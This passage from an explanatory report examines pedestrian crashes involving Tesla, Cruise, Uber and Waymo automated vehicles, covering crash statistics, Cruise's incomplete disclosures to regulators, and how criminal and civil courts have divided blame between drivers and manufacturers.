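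Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying every relevant crash in a uniform way, and the agency believes other crashes may have gone unreported as a result. Comparisons with other carmakers are also unreliable, because Tesla's cars transmit crash data automatically, while many competitors' cars could not when NHTSA began publishing the figures. CBS News' *11 more people killed in crashes involving automated-tech vehicles* reported the agency's warning that this difference alone might make Tesla's numbers look high.

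The largest gap in the evidence is how many miles owners have driven with FSD in fog, dust and glare. If all 15 crashes and incidents in the investigation involved the alleged defect, that would be one every 670,000 miles over 10 million miles of such driving, or one every 67 million miles over a billion. The figure of 3.2 million vehicles doesn't show how far owners drove with FSD, because it counts cars equipped with the system, whether or not their owners use it.

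NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode, which would separate FSD from manual driving, but not for mileage by weather. Nobody can work out the poor-visibility mileage from the total, because some owners probably switch FSD off in thick fog while others may rely on it when they can't see well. A fair comparison would also need the crash rate of people driving similar cars manually in the same conditions, including the sort of glare that drivers had already crashed in before Story stepped out to help.

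## What do crashes of cars without a human driver show?

After a crash involving a car with driver assistance, investigators first have to work out whether the person or the software was in control. In a driverless car, the software was driving and nobody on board could have corrected it, so if automated cars still often fail to recognise pedestrians, there should be evidence of this in driverless car crashes.

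Cars without a human driver are still supervised in some ways. The company decides where its cars go, how cautiously they drive, what they do after a collision and when they must ask remote staff for help. Regulators can take them off the road. If failed supervision causes a driverless crash, the failure therefore lies in these decisions, and a driver's inattention can't obscure their role.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

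At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and knocked her into the path of an empty robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her, ran over her with a front wheel, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. She survived with severe injuries, and the Nissan's driver fled.

Cruise commissioned a report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a separate technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two into a single timeline. Koopman advises readers to assume that both show Cruise in the best possible light, because the company wanted to regain public trust. The details that count against Cruise are therefore the most credible.

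The two cars had been waiting side by side at a red light. After it turned green, the pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against her signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds before the Cruise car hit her | Its speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9 | 5.5 | She enters the crosswalk |
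| 5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane |
| 2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| 2.0 | 17.6 | Cruise's software stops tracking her continuously |
| 0.78 | 18.4 | She enters the car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| 0.25 | 19.1 | The software orders braking and steering |
| 0 | 18.6 | Impact |

Darkness is a poor explanation for this crash. The software began tracking the pedestrian 38 seconds before impact and at times classified her correctly until 0.3 seconds before impact. Koopman notes that the investigators did not mention environmental conditions as a contributing factor in their reports.

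The software's first weakness was that it did not anticipate danger. The car more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. That prediction was correct, but the higher speed left the car less time to respond to anything unexpected. Koopman thinks the car may also have broken a California rule that drivers must slow down, or take other necessary action, for anyone in a crosswalk. The software then predicted paths for the pedestrian and the Nissan that could have met, but it never accounted for a possible collision between them.

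After the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the Cruise car's software tracked her only intermittently. A person who had watched that collision would have known that somebody was hurt and close by, even after losing sight of her. If a driver in the Cruise car had started to react at that moment and braked 1.5 seconds later, as hard as the Uber car in Tempe could, the car would have stopped about 25 feet short of her.

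The software was also slow to brake. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided hitting her by braking as soon as she entered its lane, even allowing for the delay in the brakes. The software took about half a second to command braking. No human driver who first noticed her at that point could have stopped in time, and Exponent used this comparison in Cruise's favour. Koopman objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard from what a computer could have done to what a reasonable person could have done. The comparison with a person is fair only if it includes the two seconds before she entered the lane, when an attentive driver would already have had a reason to brake.

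The software was designed to brake for an object even without classifying it correctly, and this helped. When it could no longer identify her, it still detected something in the road ahead and braked because the object might be a person, but it braked too late.

### Why the car moved again

The robotaxi stopped for about a twentieth of a second, then began to pull over because its software had wrongly detected an impact on the side of the car.

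The pullover was meant to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that lowers the chance of a further crash. That is sensible after a scrape with another car in a busy lane, but here the car dragged a trapped woman along the road at up to 7.7 mph. It might have continued for up to 100 feet, but one of its wheels spun against her body. The software treated this as a problem with the car's movement and brought the car to a gradual stop, still without recognising that she was there.

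A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. The car's body blocked much of the lidar's view of her near the bumper. Exponent found no fault in the hardware or software, so, as in Tempe, the system worked as designed in a situation its engineers had not prepared it for.

Better perception would have prevented the dragging, but Cruise could also have prevented it more simply, by requiring the car to stay where it was after hitting anything that might be a person until a human had looked at the video. The software would still have misjudged the collision, but the mistake would have done no further harm. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have been reluctant to do this because San Francisco had heavily criticised the company for robotaxis that stopped and blocked traffic. This is plausible, though he has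 no direct evidence of the engineers' reasons.

He also argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early. The Tempe crash shows that having a person in the seat is not enough, and a bored safety driver might well have missed the build-up to the first impact. The argument is much stronger for the dragging, because a driver doesn't need sustained attention to notice that the car has just run over somebody. Exponent itself accepted that an alert driver would not have driven on without checking.

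### Remote assistance after the impact

Cruise's remote assistants, contractors in Arizona, were connected to the car within five seconds of the impact. They could see the woman on the bonnet in a slightly delayed video and hear the bumps. By then the software was already pulling the car over, without having waited for the connection. The car came to rest less than nine seconds after hitting her.

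The remote staff had more time to help afterwards. Koopman found no sign that they or anyone else at Cruise called the emergency services. A bystander called them two minutes after the crash. When rescuers arrived, they used the car's link to the remote staff to ask them to keep it still.

Information also spread slowly inside the company. About 20 minutes after the crash, Cruise's incident team rated it a minor collision based on the remote centre's description. The team was in San Francisco, and the people who had watched the crash were in Arizona. The first internal message clearly stating that the car had moved with the woman underneath was sent at 3:45 the next morning, after staff had retrieved the remote centre's data themselves.

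### What Cruise told the regulators

By the time Cruise met officials on 3 October, more than 100 of its staff knew about the dragging. City officials saw the full video and discussed it with the company, but journalists saw a version that ended at impact. Cruise left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, says Cruise did not tell it either. The law firm Quinn Emanuel attributes this partly to a poor internet connection during the meeting and partly to Cruise not raising the matter unprompted. The firm did not interview DMV staff, so its account of the meeting is one-sided.

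None of this added to the woman's injuries, but it weakened one of the few safeguards left in a driverless service, because a regulator can't judge whether cars should stay on the road without knowing what they do after a collision. Cruise's chief executive considered the crash extremely rare, and the company kept its fleet running. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, and nine days later the company recalled 950 vehicles. Its chief executive resigned, and it cut 24% of its staff.

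### The Santa Monica crash

Waymo's best-documented collision with a pedestrian happened in clear daylight. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, one of its cars hit a nine-year-old girl near her elementary school in Santa Monica, California. These details come from the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which drew on video from the school and the car.

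The Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left at a stop sign into a street where five vehicles in the opposite lane were queuing to enter the same junction. The girl got out of the last one, walked to its front and ran across the road behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a tall SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph, and it braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

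Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed the car from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. A car at 6 mph has about an eighth of the kinetic energy it has at 17 mph. If this account is accurate, the software braked promptly, unlike the software in the Tempe crash, which detected Herzberg more than five seconds before impact but barely slowed the car.

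Remote assistance could not have helped before the impact. A car braking at 7 m/s², the limit Uber set for its software in 2018, slows from 17 to 6 mph in about 0.7 seconds, which is too little time for a remote assistant to step in. After the impact, a remote assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. Unlike the Cruise car, the Waymo waited for a human before it moved.

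### Should the car have been going slower?

Waymo also claims that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. The figure comes from a model that Waymo calls peer-reviewed but does not name. Waymo (2022) presented research on how quickly an attentive driver responds when a crash is imminent, and the new estimate may use that work.

The estimate may be accurate about reactions, but it puts the human in "this same situation", which presumably means passing the queue at 17 mph. Some attentive drivers would have slowed down beforehand because children were getting out of cars beside a school. Comparing the two drivers at the same starting speed doesn't show whether that speed was right.

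If the Waymo had been traveling at 15 mph instead of 17, with the same braking from the same point, it would have stopped before reaching the girl. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car needs the same distance to slow from 17 to 6 mph as to stop completely from about 15.9 mph (17² − 6² ≈ 15.9²). This calculation relies on Waymo's rounded speeds, and a slower car would also have arrived slightly later, when she had run further.

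Part of the street has a 15 mph limit for the school. The crash happened about 40 feet beyond the end of that stretch, where the limit is 25 mph. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, a local news article, argues that the car was probably speeding moments earlier. That is possible but far from certain, because the car had just turned from a stop sign and was probably still accelerating. Even gentle acceleration would take it from 15 to 17 mph in the 30 feet or so before it braked. The NTSB has not published the car's speed inside the 15 mph stretch.

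Even obeying the speed limit may not have been enough. In the *ODI Resume* (2026) that opened its investigation, NHTSA asks whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. The document also mentions a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles. NHTSA is also examining how Waymo's cars are meant to behave around schools, whether they keep to speed limits, and what this one did after the impact.

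This is a question of driving policy more than perception. No software can detect a child completely hidden behind a large SUV, so a car can protect that child only by slowing down in case someone is there. Waymo chooses how much its cars slow down, and slowing down more lengthens the journey but reduces the risk to people outside the car.

### Where the federal investigations stand

NHTSA opened its investigation on 28 January 2026, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation system. A Reuters report of 9 November, published by Claims Journal as *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), mentioned that investigation but still gave no result. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it released its preliminary account on 3 March.

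Reuters reported a further federal inquiry into how Waymo's cars behave around school buses. Drivers must stop for a bus with flashing red lights because children may be crossing. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations by Waymo cars. In one, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Blad (2026), in Education Week, describes the Santa Monica crash as the latest example of concerns that school districts had already raised.

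Waymo said it had finished updating the software by mid-November 2025, and it announced a formal recall in December. But NHTSA found that most of the violations happened after the update, so it is now checking whether the remedy worked in 2,895 vehicles.

A safety driver who keeps passing stopped school buses endangers the children on one route, but every car in a driverless fleet may share the same mistake, with no driver to correct it, until the company finds a fix that works. Mistakes are also easier to find in a fleet and, in principle, can be corrected in every car at once. The school bus violations suggest that Waymo's process for finding and correcting mistakes is slower or less reliable than the company believed.

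### How often driverless cars injure pedestrians

Individual crashes can't show how common the problem is. Waymo has by far the most relevant data, which it publishes itself. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and had been in 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian. Waymo estimates that average human drivers would have had 93 such crashes over the same distance, so its rate was 93% lower.

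The 93 is an estimate, built up in several steps:

1. Waymo's researchers took police-reported crashes and mileage for ordinary passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaving out freeways.
2. They gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, which tend to be busier and riskier.
3. They raised the human injury figures to account for the 32% of injury crashes that, by NHTSA's estimate, nobody reports to the police.

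The last step favours Waymo but doesn't explain the result. Without it, the expected number would fall from 93 to about 63, and Waymo's rate would still be 89% lower.

Waymo's summary of pedestrian crashes marks the difference as statistically significant but does not state an interval. With 7 observed crashes, a standard 95% interval for the underlying number runs from about 3 to 14, which corresponds to a reduction of roughly 84% to 97%. This treats the comparison figure of 93 crashes as exact, so the true uncertainty is greater.

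The result has also been stable. Waymo's *New Study*, which summarizes a paper by the company's own researchers published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, reported a 92% reduction after 56.7 million miles, about a fifth of the present distance.

The human drivers in this comparison include people who were drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, so the figures don't establish that Waymo's software is safer than a careful driver. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where pedestrians are rare but a collision is usually much worse. According to analysts cited in Quartz (2026), the figures are also limited because the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

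### Are the cars as good after dark?

Waymo does not break down its pedestrian crashes by lighting. In its September 2026 statement, it lists people "stepping into a crosswalk at dusk" among those its cars protect, but gives no figures for dusk or night. Its benchmark for human drivers can't be adjusted for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages.

This omission could bias the comparison in either direction, because crash rates are generally higher late at night. The comparison favors human drivers if Waymo's cars do an unusually large share of their driving then, and favors Waymo if they do an unusually small share.

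Even so, the small number of crashes limits how bad Waymo's night-time record could be. If a third of the 93 expected crashes, or 31, would have happened in the dark, and all 7 of Waymo's did, its rate in the dark would still be 77% lower than the human rate. The third is only an illustration, but Waymo's record at night could look worse than the average driver's only if fewer than 7 of the 93 expected crashes would have happened in the dark.

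That is reassuring about Waymo's cars, but they carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, so the reassurance doesn't extend to cars that rely on cameras alone.

### Checks from outside the company

Insurance claims offer a partly independent check, because the people who file them don't work for Waymo. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo's cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than human drivers overall. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, many of which have automatic emergency braking, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The comparison doesn't separate out pedestrians.

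In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) of the University of California, Berkeley, compared crashes per mile for automated cars and human Uber drivers in San Francisco. Driverless Waymo cars crashed less often than the Uber drivers, driverless Cruise cars crashed more often, and automated cars with a safety driver crashed at almost the same rate. The researchers considered the samples too small to say whether automated cars were safer or more dangerous than human drivers. Their Uber data also came from 2020, when the pandemic had changed the city's traffic.

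Chen and Shladover's result for Cruise shows why it matters who chooses the comparison. Cruise had announced that, over their first million driverless miles, its cars had 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers. Chen and Shladover found that the study behind the human figure may have counted some crashes twice, which would overstate the human collision rate. Neither comparison establishes how safe Cruise was, but anyone who relied on the company's figure in the summer of 2023 would have been far too confident in it. Waymo's methods are more open because it publishes the crash identifiers and mileage that outsiders need to repeat its calculations.

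The finding about safety drivers is harder to interpret because companies tend to use them for their newest software and in areas where the cars have less experience, while driverless cars have already passed the company's tests for going without one. The finding might mean that safety drivers add little, or it might reflect these differences.

### The dawn and dusk finding

*A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024), a widely reported study, does suggest a problem in poor light. It compared about 35,000 crashes of ordinary vehicles with about 2,100 crashes of vehicles that had automated driving or driver assistance. Automated driving did better in most matched situations, but the study reported that the odds of a crash with automated driving were 5.25 times as high as with a human driver at dawn or dusk, and almost twice as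 high when turning.

The main difficulty is that the study had data on crashes but not on mileage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that over the same distance human drivers have 96 crashes in daylight and 4 at dawn or dusk, while automated cars have 10 and 2. The automated cars have half as many crashes at dawn and dusk, but they have 0.2 of these crashes for every daylight crash, against 0.04 for human drivers. A comparison of crashes alone would therefore make them look almost five times as dangerous at dawn and dusk, because their safety advantage is even larger in daylight.

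Automated-vehicle companies must report even very minor contacts, whereas figures for human drivers come mostly from the police, who never hear about many small crashes. The data also mix supervised and driverless cars. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids some of these problems by including only crashes during driverless operation and allowing for differences in police reporting, but it too compares types of crash without mileage, so it can't give crash rates.

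The dawn and dusk result might still reflect a real effect, because low sun can saturate a camera, as in the Tesla crashes in glare. But the study counted all kinds of crashes, most of them with other vehicles, so it is weak evidence that automated cars miss pedestrians at dawn and dusk, and it doesn't show that they miss them at night.

### How common are missed pedestrians?

Uber's own record before Tempe would not have singled out pedestrians as the main danger. In 33 of its test cars' 37 earlier crashes and incidents, another vehicle hit the Uber car, usually from behind. The NTSB's list of the other four contains no case in which an Uber car hit a pedestrian:

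- One car struck a bent bicycle-lane post that stuck out into its lane.
- One safety driver swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car.
- In two cases, a passing pedestrian damaged a stationary Uber car.

Only the first looks like a failure to recognise or avoid an obstacle. But 37 incidents are too few to be reassuring about something rare. Even if 8% of such incidents involved hitting a pedestrian, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none in 37. Safety drivers also prevented an unknown number of collisions by taking over, and the software errors in those cases never entered the crash record. The list covers only crashes in which both the software and the driver failed, or in which somebody else drove into the car.

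Driverless cars have no human driver who can fail to supervise them, so Waymo's 7 injury crashes are a better guide to missed pedestrians. They set a low upper limit on how often Waymo's software injures a pedestrian because it failed to detect them. The true number is probably lower, because the 7 include crashes regardless of fault and presumably include the one in Santa Monica, where by Waymo's account the software detected the girl at once.

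The ceiling applies only to injuries, not to how often the software misses pedestrians. If the software overlooks somebody who then steps back onto the kerb, nobody files a report. Waymo could estimate how often this happens by having people check a random sample of its day and night recordings for pedestrians the software failed to track. Its public safety figures don't include such a count.

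## How have courts and the public divided the blame?

When a driverless car injures somebody, there is no driver to prosecute or sue, so attention turns to the company. If a person was supposed to be supervising the software, a court may also have to decide how much that person is to blame. After the fatal night-time crash in Tempe, the safety driver was the only person convicted of a crime, and no court ruled on Uber's role. By contrast, after a fatal night-time crash in Key Largo, Florida, in 2019, a jury put two-thirds of the fault on a distracted Tesla owner but ordered Tesla to pay $243 million.

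The two cases differ partly because criminal and civil courts ask different questions.

### What each kind of fault requires

A prosecutor has to prove every element of an offence beyond reasonable doubt, usually including a guilty state of mind. For negligent homicide in Arizona, the accused must have caused a death by failing to notice a substantial and unjustifiable risk. That failure must be a gross deviation from how a reasonable person would behave, so ordinary carelessness isn't enough.

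Negligence is a civil claim for compensation. The injured person has to show only that, more likely than not, the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell short of what a reasonable person would have done, and so caused the harm. An employer normally also pays for the negligence of its employees at work, even if its managers did nothing wrong.

A product-defect claim concerns the car's design rather than the driver's conduct. Florida uses two tests, which Tesla (2025) set out when it asked the judge to overturn the Key Largo verdict. A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in intended or foreseeable use. It is also defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and not using that design made the product unreasonably dangerous.

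Comparative fault applies when more than one party may be responsible. The jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault, and the court uses these percentages to calculate what each one pays.

When the NTSB named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause of the Tempe crash, it did not decide whether her lapse was a gross deviation from reasonable conduct or whether the car's design was defective. Federal law keeps the board's conclusions out of civil suits for damages, but courts can admit its investigators' factual reports. Lawyers still argue about which reports are admissible. In the Key Largo case, the two sides disputed before trial whether the jury could see NTSB reports, according to Midpage's case summary *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*.

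### Tempe: one conviction and a private settlement

Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, was the first official to assign blame in public, and she pointed to the victim. The day after the crash, she told the San Francisco Chronicle that either a human or a computer driver would have had difficulty avoiding it because Herzberg had come out of the shadows. Three months later, Moir's department called the crash "entirely avoidable" and faulted Vasquez for not doing her job.

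By then Uber had settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter. They reached an agreement on 28 March 2018, ten days after her death, and did not disclose the terms or say who they thought was at fault.

If Herzberg's family had gone to trial, Uber might have owed about the same whether the jury blamed the software or the driver. The company had built the software and employed the driver, so it would probably have had to pay for either one's failure. Its best argument for paying less would have been that Herzberg was partly at fault, since Arizona juries can reduce damages by the victim's share of the fault.

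The prosecutor's office in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had run a campaign against drunk driving with Uber, so it passed the criminal case to neighbouring Yavapai County. On 4 March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She said her office had reviewed the evidence thoroughly, but she did not explain why it fell short. She also thought the dashcam video probably misrepresented what happened, and recommended an expert analysis of what the driver would or should have seen. With Uber cleared, Maricopa County no longer had a conflict of interest, so Polk sent the case back.

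Arizona's law on corporate crime suggests why a case against Uber would have been difficult. A company can be guilty if it fails to carry out a specific legal duty, or if a director or senior manager takes part in the offence or recklessly tolerates it. The state had imposed almost no specific duties on companies testing automated cars. Reckless tolerance was a more promising argument, because Uber rarely checked the video even though it knew that safety drivers had broken its phone rule. But the NTSB published that evidence eight months after Polk's decision, and a prosecutor would still have had to connect it to a particular senior manager.

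A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in August 2020. Announcing the charge, Maricopa County Attorney Allister Adel said that anyone who gets behind the wheel has a responsibility to operate the car safely and lawfully. She held a safety driver to the same standard as any other motorist, even though the software was steering and Uber had designed the job.

In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of probation. The prosecutor told the court that her one job had been to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyers had disputed the evidence about her phone and argued that Uber shared the blame, but no jury weighed those arguments because she pleaded guilty.

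In Arizona, endangerment means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. The offence doesn't require a death, so a prosecutor doesn't need to prove what caused one. Vasquez's conviction therefore establishes that she knowingly took a serious risk with other people's safety, but not that she, rather than the software or Uber's managers, caused Herzberg's death.

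### Key Largo: a jury looks at the design

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road in Key Largo with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at more than 60 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, had got out of the Tahoe to look at the sky (Fortune, 2025). The Tahoe struck them both, killing her and seriously injuring him, according to an order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida.

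Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, another case summary, says the car's system had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the pedestrians. Tesla agrees that the car detected the Tahoe and correctly identified it as a hazard outside its lane, but says this happened in "shadow mode", in which software collects data for future features and cannot brake or steer. As in Tempe, the software had detected something in time, but the car's design kept it from braking.

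Angulo and Benavides Leon's estate sued Tesla. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed their claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation. She let a jury decide whether the design was defective and the warnings inadequate, and whether Tesla should pay punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. The plaintiffs argued that the design had three defects:

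| Alleged defect | Plaintiffs' argument | Tesla's answer |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on where Autopilot worked | It should have been unavailable on a road it was not designed for | Only one 2019 model had such a limit, and that was a hands-free system |
| Weak driver monitoring | It did not make McGee watch the road | It followed normal practice, and only four cars used cameras to monitor drivers |
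| Limited emergency braking | The car should have braked for the Tahoe it had detected | No 2019 car could have stopped at that speed with the driver accelerating |

Tesla's answer on braking is the most convincing of the three. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. Florida juries must also judge a design by what was technically possible when the car was made. Tesla also argues that braking for objects outside the lane would have caused more false alarms, the same concern that led Uber to suppress emergency braking.

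Tesla's defence of the monitoring is weaker. It argues that McGee was in control because the system detected his hands on the wheel continuously for the last 20 seconds. But he spent part of that time looking for a phone on the floor. The system still registered him as attentive, so it was measuring the wrong thing, as the plaintiffs claimed. It had also locked him out on earlier drives for taking his hands off the wheel, so it already had a record of his misuse.

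It is harder to show that limiting where Autopilot worked or monitoring the driver better would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs said that McGee had relied on Autopilot to slow down or stop for obstacles. If so, he might not have reached for his dropped phone in a car without Autopilot. But people also reach for dropped phones in ordinary cars. McGee also drove that road every week, and he agreed at trial that on earlier trips the car had stopped at the sign only because he pressed the brake.

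In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla, and set compensation at $129 million. The law firm Hanson Bridgett reports that $59 million of this was for Benavides Leon's parents; the other $70 million was for Angulo. Tesla owes 33% of the compensation, about $42.6 million, which Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* breaks down as $19.5 million to the estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant.

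In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) supported the company, as did the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia.

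The states asked the court to throw out the verdict or else cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. This would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million if the court counts only the $42.6 million in compensation that Tesla owes. Three times the full $129 million would be more than the jury awarded, so using that figure would not reduce the damages.

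In September, the plaintiffs replied that the jury had heard enough evidence that McGee was misled about Autopilot (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

### What 67% and 33% measure

The jury assigned two-thirds of the blame to McGee and one-third to Tesla, but these are not shares of causation. To hold Tesla liable at all, the jury had to accept that a defect in the car or its warnings was a cause of the harm. McGee admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. If both points are right, the defect and McGee's inattention were each a but-for cause of the whole crash, so their shares of causation would add up to 200%.

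The percentages measure responsibility instead. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts: Apportionment of Liability* (2000), an influential summary of US law, juries should consider how each party created the risk, including whether it knew of the danger or was indifferent to it, and how strongly its conduct was connected to the harm. The jury therefore combines causation with a judgement about how badly each party behaved. There is no formula for doing this, so another jury could hear the same evidence and reasonably choose 50–50.

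Each party's share of the blame also depends on who else is on the list. Florida juries can assign fault to someone who is not a defendant, which is how McGee got his 67%. If the plaintiffs had also blamed whoever was responsible for the lighting at the junction, for example, the jury would have had to divide the 100% among three parties, and at least one of the other shares would have fallen even though the facts of the crash were the same.

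The same division of fault can lead to different payouts depending on who was hurt. People injured by a car they were supervising have their compensation reduced by their own share of the fault, and in many states they get nothing if they were mostly at fault. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that most people killed in Autopilot crashes are the drivers, so the same 67–33 split would usually mean that Tesla paid nothing. The victims in this case were bystanders, so McGee's fault did not reduce their compensation, though they could not collect his share from Tesla.

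The punitive damages don't follow the percentages of responsibility. The jury assigned Tesla half as much responsibility as McGee, the driver, but punitive damages made up more than four-fifths of what Tesla was ordered to pay. Someone who knew only the size of the award might think that the jury mainly blamed the software.

### The moral crumple zone

The term "moral crumple zone" comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the person nearest the controls to the part of a car that crumples in a collision to protect the people inside. A human operator who had only limited control over what the system did takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

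One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the situation, and much of the early blame went to them rather than to the display's designers. Elish attributes this to ideas about responsibility that still centred on the operator, even though control had moved to automated equipment over several decades.

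The criminal case in Tempe fits this description in one respect, because only Vasquez was convicted even though Uber's managers designed the test programme.

But Elish's argument is about blame that goes to the wrong person, and a conviction alone doesn't show that it did. Vasquez had little say in how the programme worked, but she could choose where to look, so it is fair to blame her for looking away. It is easier to criticise the outcome for sparing the people who designed her job, who faced no legal consequence beyond a private settlement paid by their employer.

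The Key Largo case fits less well. The driver got 67% of the blame, but he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, so his larger share is weak evidence that he was a scapegoat. The company was also far from protected. In an earlier trial, however, the first over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury found that Tesla bore no blame, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

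These cases suggest that who gets blamed depends partly on whether the case is criminal or civil. A prosecutor can prove a driver's lapse with a few minutes of video, but proving that a company committed a crime takes evidence about what its managers knew. In a civil suit, the victims' lawyers can demand the company's documents, and they have good reason to look for its mistakes because it has far more money than the driver. Three cases are too few to establish this pattern, and most other suits have ended in settlements. Jalopnik reports that Tesla has settled at least four more Autopilot cases since the Key Largo verdict.

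### Do people blame the human more?

Experiments can test for a bias against human drivers more directly, because researchers can keep the crash the same and change only who was driving. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) did this in *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*. Participants read about hypothetical cars that had killed a pedestrian. Each car had a primary driver, which did the driving, and a secondary driver, which could override it, and either could be a person or a machine.

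In some of the stories, the primary driver would have avoided the pedestrian, but the secondary driver took over and caused the collision. Only the secondary driver had made a mistake, and participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine.

In other stories, both drivers made a mistake, because the primary driver was heading for the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to step in. When a person and a machine shared control in these stories, participants blamed the machine less than the person and considered it less of a cause of the death, although its mistake was described the same way.

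The Tempe crash was of this second type, in which a machine drives and a person fails to step in. The researchers concluded that the public may react too weakly to a software fault when a human could have corrected it. If jurors do the same, verdicts will put too little pressure on manufacturers, so the researchers suggested that national safety rules may be needed.

Other research suggests that people aren't generally lenient towards machines. *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (Liu and Du, 2022) reports four experiments, with 1,045 participants in total, in which people judged a crash more harshly when the automation caused it than when the human caused an equivalent one. The two results are compatible if people hold machines to a high standard but shift their attention to the human when the human makes a mistake.

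Short written stories leave out most of what decides a real case. A jury hears several weeks of evidence about advertising, staffing and earlier crashes, and it sets damages as well as blame. The Key Largo jurors blamed the driver more than Tesla, as the experiments by Awad and colleagues would predict, but the $200 million they awarded in punitive damages was not a weak reaction to Tesla's part in the crash.

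### Two ways to reallocate liability

William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, whose analysis of the Cruise crash appeared earlier, propose in *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023) that courts treat the software as a "computer driver" that owes other road users the same duty of care as a human driver. If it drove in a way that would be negligent for a person, the manufacturer would be liable.

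The main advantage of Widen and Koopman's rule is that it would make suing cheaper. To prove a design defect, an injured pedestrian usually needs experts who can examine the software and describe a better design. Few people can afford that unless their injuries are severe. Under the rule, the pedestrian would only have to show what they would in a suit against a human driver, such as that the car ran a red light.

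*The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (2023) proposes a rule for shared control. When the software asks a person to take over, that person would have at least ten seconds before a failure to respond could count as negligence. In the Tempe crash, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

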